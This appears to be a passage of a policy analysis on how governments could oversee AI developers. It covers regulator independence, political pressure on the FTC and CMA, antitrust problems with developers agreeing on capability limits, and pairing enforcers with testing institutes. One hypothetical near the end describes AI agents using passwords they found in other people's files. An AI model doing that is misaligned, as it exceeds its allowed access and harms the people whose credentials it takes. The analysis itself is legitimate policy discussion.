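The main practical objection to creating a new regulator is delay. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the AI Office sent its first compulsory requests more than five years later. A new American or British regulator would also have to hire from the same small pool of experts as the developers, which pay far more. A competition authority could start with its existing powers while the legislature worked on something better, although legislators might then feel less urgency.

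Approving models can also make a regulator a worse investigator. If it allowed a release in March, evidence of danger in June would embarrass it as well as the developer. Congress dealt with this problem in transport in 1974, when it made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Department of Transportation. The Board investigates crashes, while the department's Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The Board can demand evidence and criticise the regulator, but it can't ground an aircraft itself. The law also keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. A similar body for AI could ask about near misses without having approved the model or being able to punish the developer.

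### Who can lean on the investigators

In January 2025 the British government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK. Ministers had been asking regulators for ideas to increase growth, and thought the CMA could do more to encourage investment. Rachel Reeves, then the chancellor, said Bokkerink had recognised that it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's direction. That May the government issued a strategic steer asking the CMA to support growth. The CMA must take a steer into account but doesn't have to follow it.

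An elected government may reasonably want its regulators to consider growth, and the CMA's independent groups still make the final decisions in market investigations. But the government also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, and CMA staff planning a demanding study of those companies would know that their last chair had lost his job over the agency's direction. They might choose a milder study even if no minister asked them to.

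The UK AI Security Institute faces this conflict even more directly, because it belongs to the department responsible for expanding Britain's AI industry. Its evaluators can report honestly, but they don't control the department's priorities or budget.

In the United States, the official in charge of the FTC's investigation of AI developers also has a job in the White House's AI effort. On 4 October 2026, four days after the FTC confirmed the investigation, President Trump named the leaders of a Super Intelligence Force. The FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, heads it with the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*) and has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence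 Force*).

Five days later, the force responded to Anthropic's disclosure about government websites by announcing that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately. Five days after that, Ferguson's agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI its demands for documents. Ferguson was therefore helping to lead both the government's public response to Anthropic's disclosure and a legal investigation of the company. Outsiders cannot check whether he kept the two roles separate.

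Trump said the force would keep America ahead in AI, protect the interests of all Americans, and consult consumers, religious groups and companies. In January 2025 Ferguson warned against "charg[ing] headlong" into AI regulation, which he feared could drive development to hostile countries. He has since argued that companies shouldn't release AI systems that aren't safe. His emphasis has changed along with the administration's, but the incidents of 2026 would have given any regulator a reason to reconsider.

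The White House also has more control over the testing centre than the centre's place in the Commerce Department suggests. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official mentioned coordination problems. Closer coordination could help in an emergency, since the people who understand a flaw would be near those who can respond to it. But it would also make it harder for the centre to publish a finding that the White House dislikes.

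Anthropic warned investors in the share prospectus it made public on 26 October that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that the company said it might face investigations or selective enforcement, but did not name Trump. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives the same day. Curi thought this appeared to confirm the warning.

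A prospectus is weak evidence of bias, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. Other companies also received demands from the FTC. But Anthropic has better evidence from another dispute. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that a district court found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

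None of this shows that the FTC's investigation is retaliation. But if a developer's lawyers think an official may be looking for a reason to punish the company, they will read every question narrowly, and the FTC will learn less even if its motives are proper.

A dedicated regulator would face the same pressures, because governments would choose its leaders and set its budget. Fixed terms for its leaders and secure funding would help. So would a duty to publish findings within a set time, because ministers would find it harder to suppress a report than to delay it indefinitely.

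### When competitors agree to slow down

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI developers agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. A competition lawyer would see this as rivals agreeing to hold back their best products.

Suspicion of agreements between competitors is sometimes justified. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do better. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers could similarly use an agreed safety limit to avoid expensive research or keep out a new rival.

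American courts are particularly wary of the argument that competition is dangerous. Engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competing is itself harmful. Developers who said that racing to release models was unsafe would be making a similar claim.

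Putting a competition authority in charge of safety inquiries could discourage agreements that might make AI safer. A developer would hesitate to discuss a joint limit with rivals if the agency that asks about its safeguards might also sue over the discussion. The developer might also leave those talks out of its answers to the inquiry.

The usual reply is that the authorities can say in advance what they will allow. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice announced that companies could share information about cyber threats without much risk under competition law, as long as they didn't share prices or business plans. In 2023 the CMA published guidance on environmental agreements, invited companies to discuss their plans, and said it did not expect to fine those that had consulted it and followed its advice. A competition authority may even be the best judge of whether a limit is about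 safety, because it has long experience of companies presenting cartels as something else.

Guidance offers companies limited protection in the United States, where customers and rivals can sue for three times their losses even if an agency has sent a favorable letter. Encouragement from the White House wouldn't prevent such suits either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval of oil companies' scheme to raise prices did not give the companies immunity. In December 2024 the FTC and the Department of Justice also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies with less to rely on.

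Congress could exempt agreements on safety limits from antitrust law. To keep the exemption from protecting a cartel, Congress might require developers to publish the limit, let any company join the agreement, and have an outside body check the evidence for the limit. Agreements on prices, customers or wages would remain illegal. British ministers can exclude agreements from competition law for exceptional reasons of public policy, and did so in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic.

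A regulator with the power to set the limit would largely avoid the problem. Developers would be obeying a rule instead of agreeing with each other, and a holdout couldn't gain customers by ignoring the rule. But the rule would apply only in the regulator's jurisdiction, while a voluntary agreement could include developers in several countries.

### One body to compel, another to interpret

Governments could also combine the existing bodies. Britain already has a Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which the CMA works with Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority. The members share research and try to give companies consistent advice. But the forum has no powers of its own, and each regulator can act only within its own remit. None of the four can investigate weapons risks, so they couldn't do it through the forum either.

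The UK AI Security Institute isn't a member, but it has much of the expertise the others lack and could work with the CMA directly. Suppose the CMA opened a market study of AI agents and demanded incident logs from three developers. Institute specialists seconded to the CMA could read the logs and notice, for example, that all three developers' agents had used passwords they found in other people's files. The specialists could then suggest further tests to ask the developers about, which the CMA's own staff might not have known to do.

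The arrangement would still be limited to the CMA's purposes. If the specialists found evidence of a danger unrelated to consumers, the restrictions on sharing information could stop them from using it in the institute's own tests.

Developers might also become less open with the institute. They let it test their models partly because it can't punish them, and they could stop if its staff spent half the year helping an enforcer. A legal right to test models could free the institute from relying on their goodwill. Different people could also do the two jobs, though neither body has many staff to spare.

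An American version could have the FTC send 6(b) orders and the testing centre interpret the replies. This would give the public two judgements, but the same political pressure could affect both. Ferguson at the FTC helps to lead a White House task force, and the centre's staff report informally to a White House office. A second opinion would be more convincing from an expert panel whose members the administration couldn't dismiss and which could publish its disagreement with the FTC.
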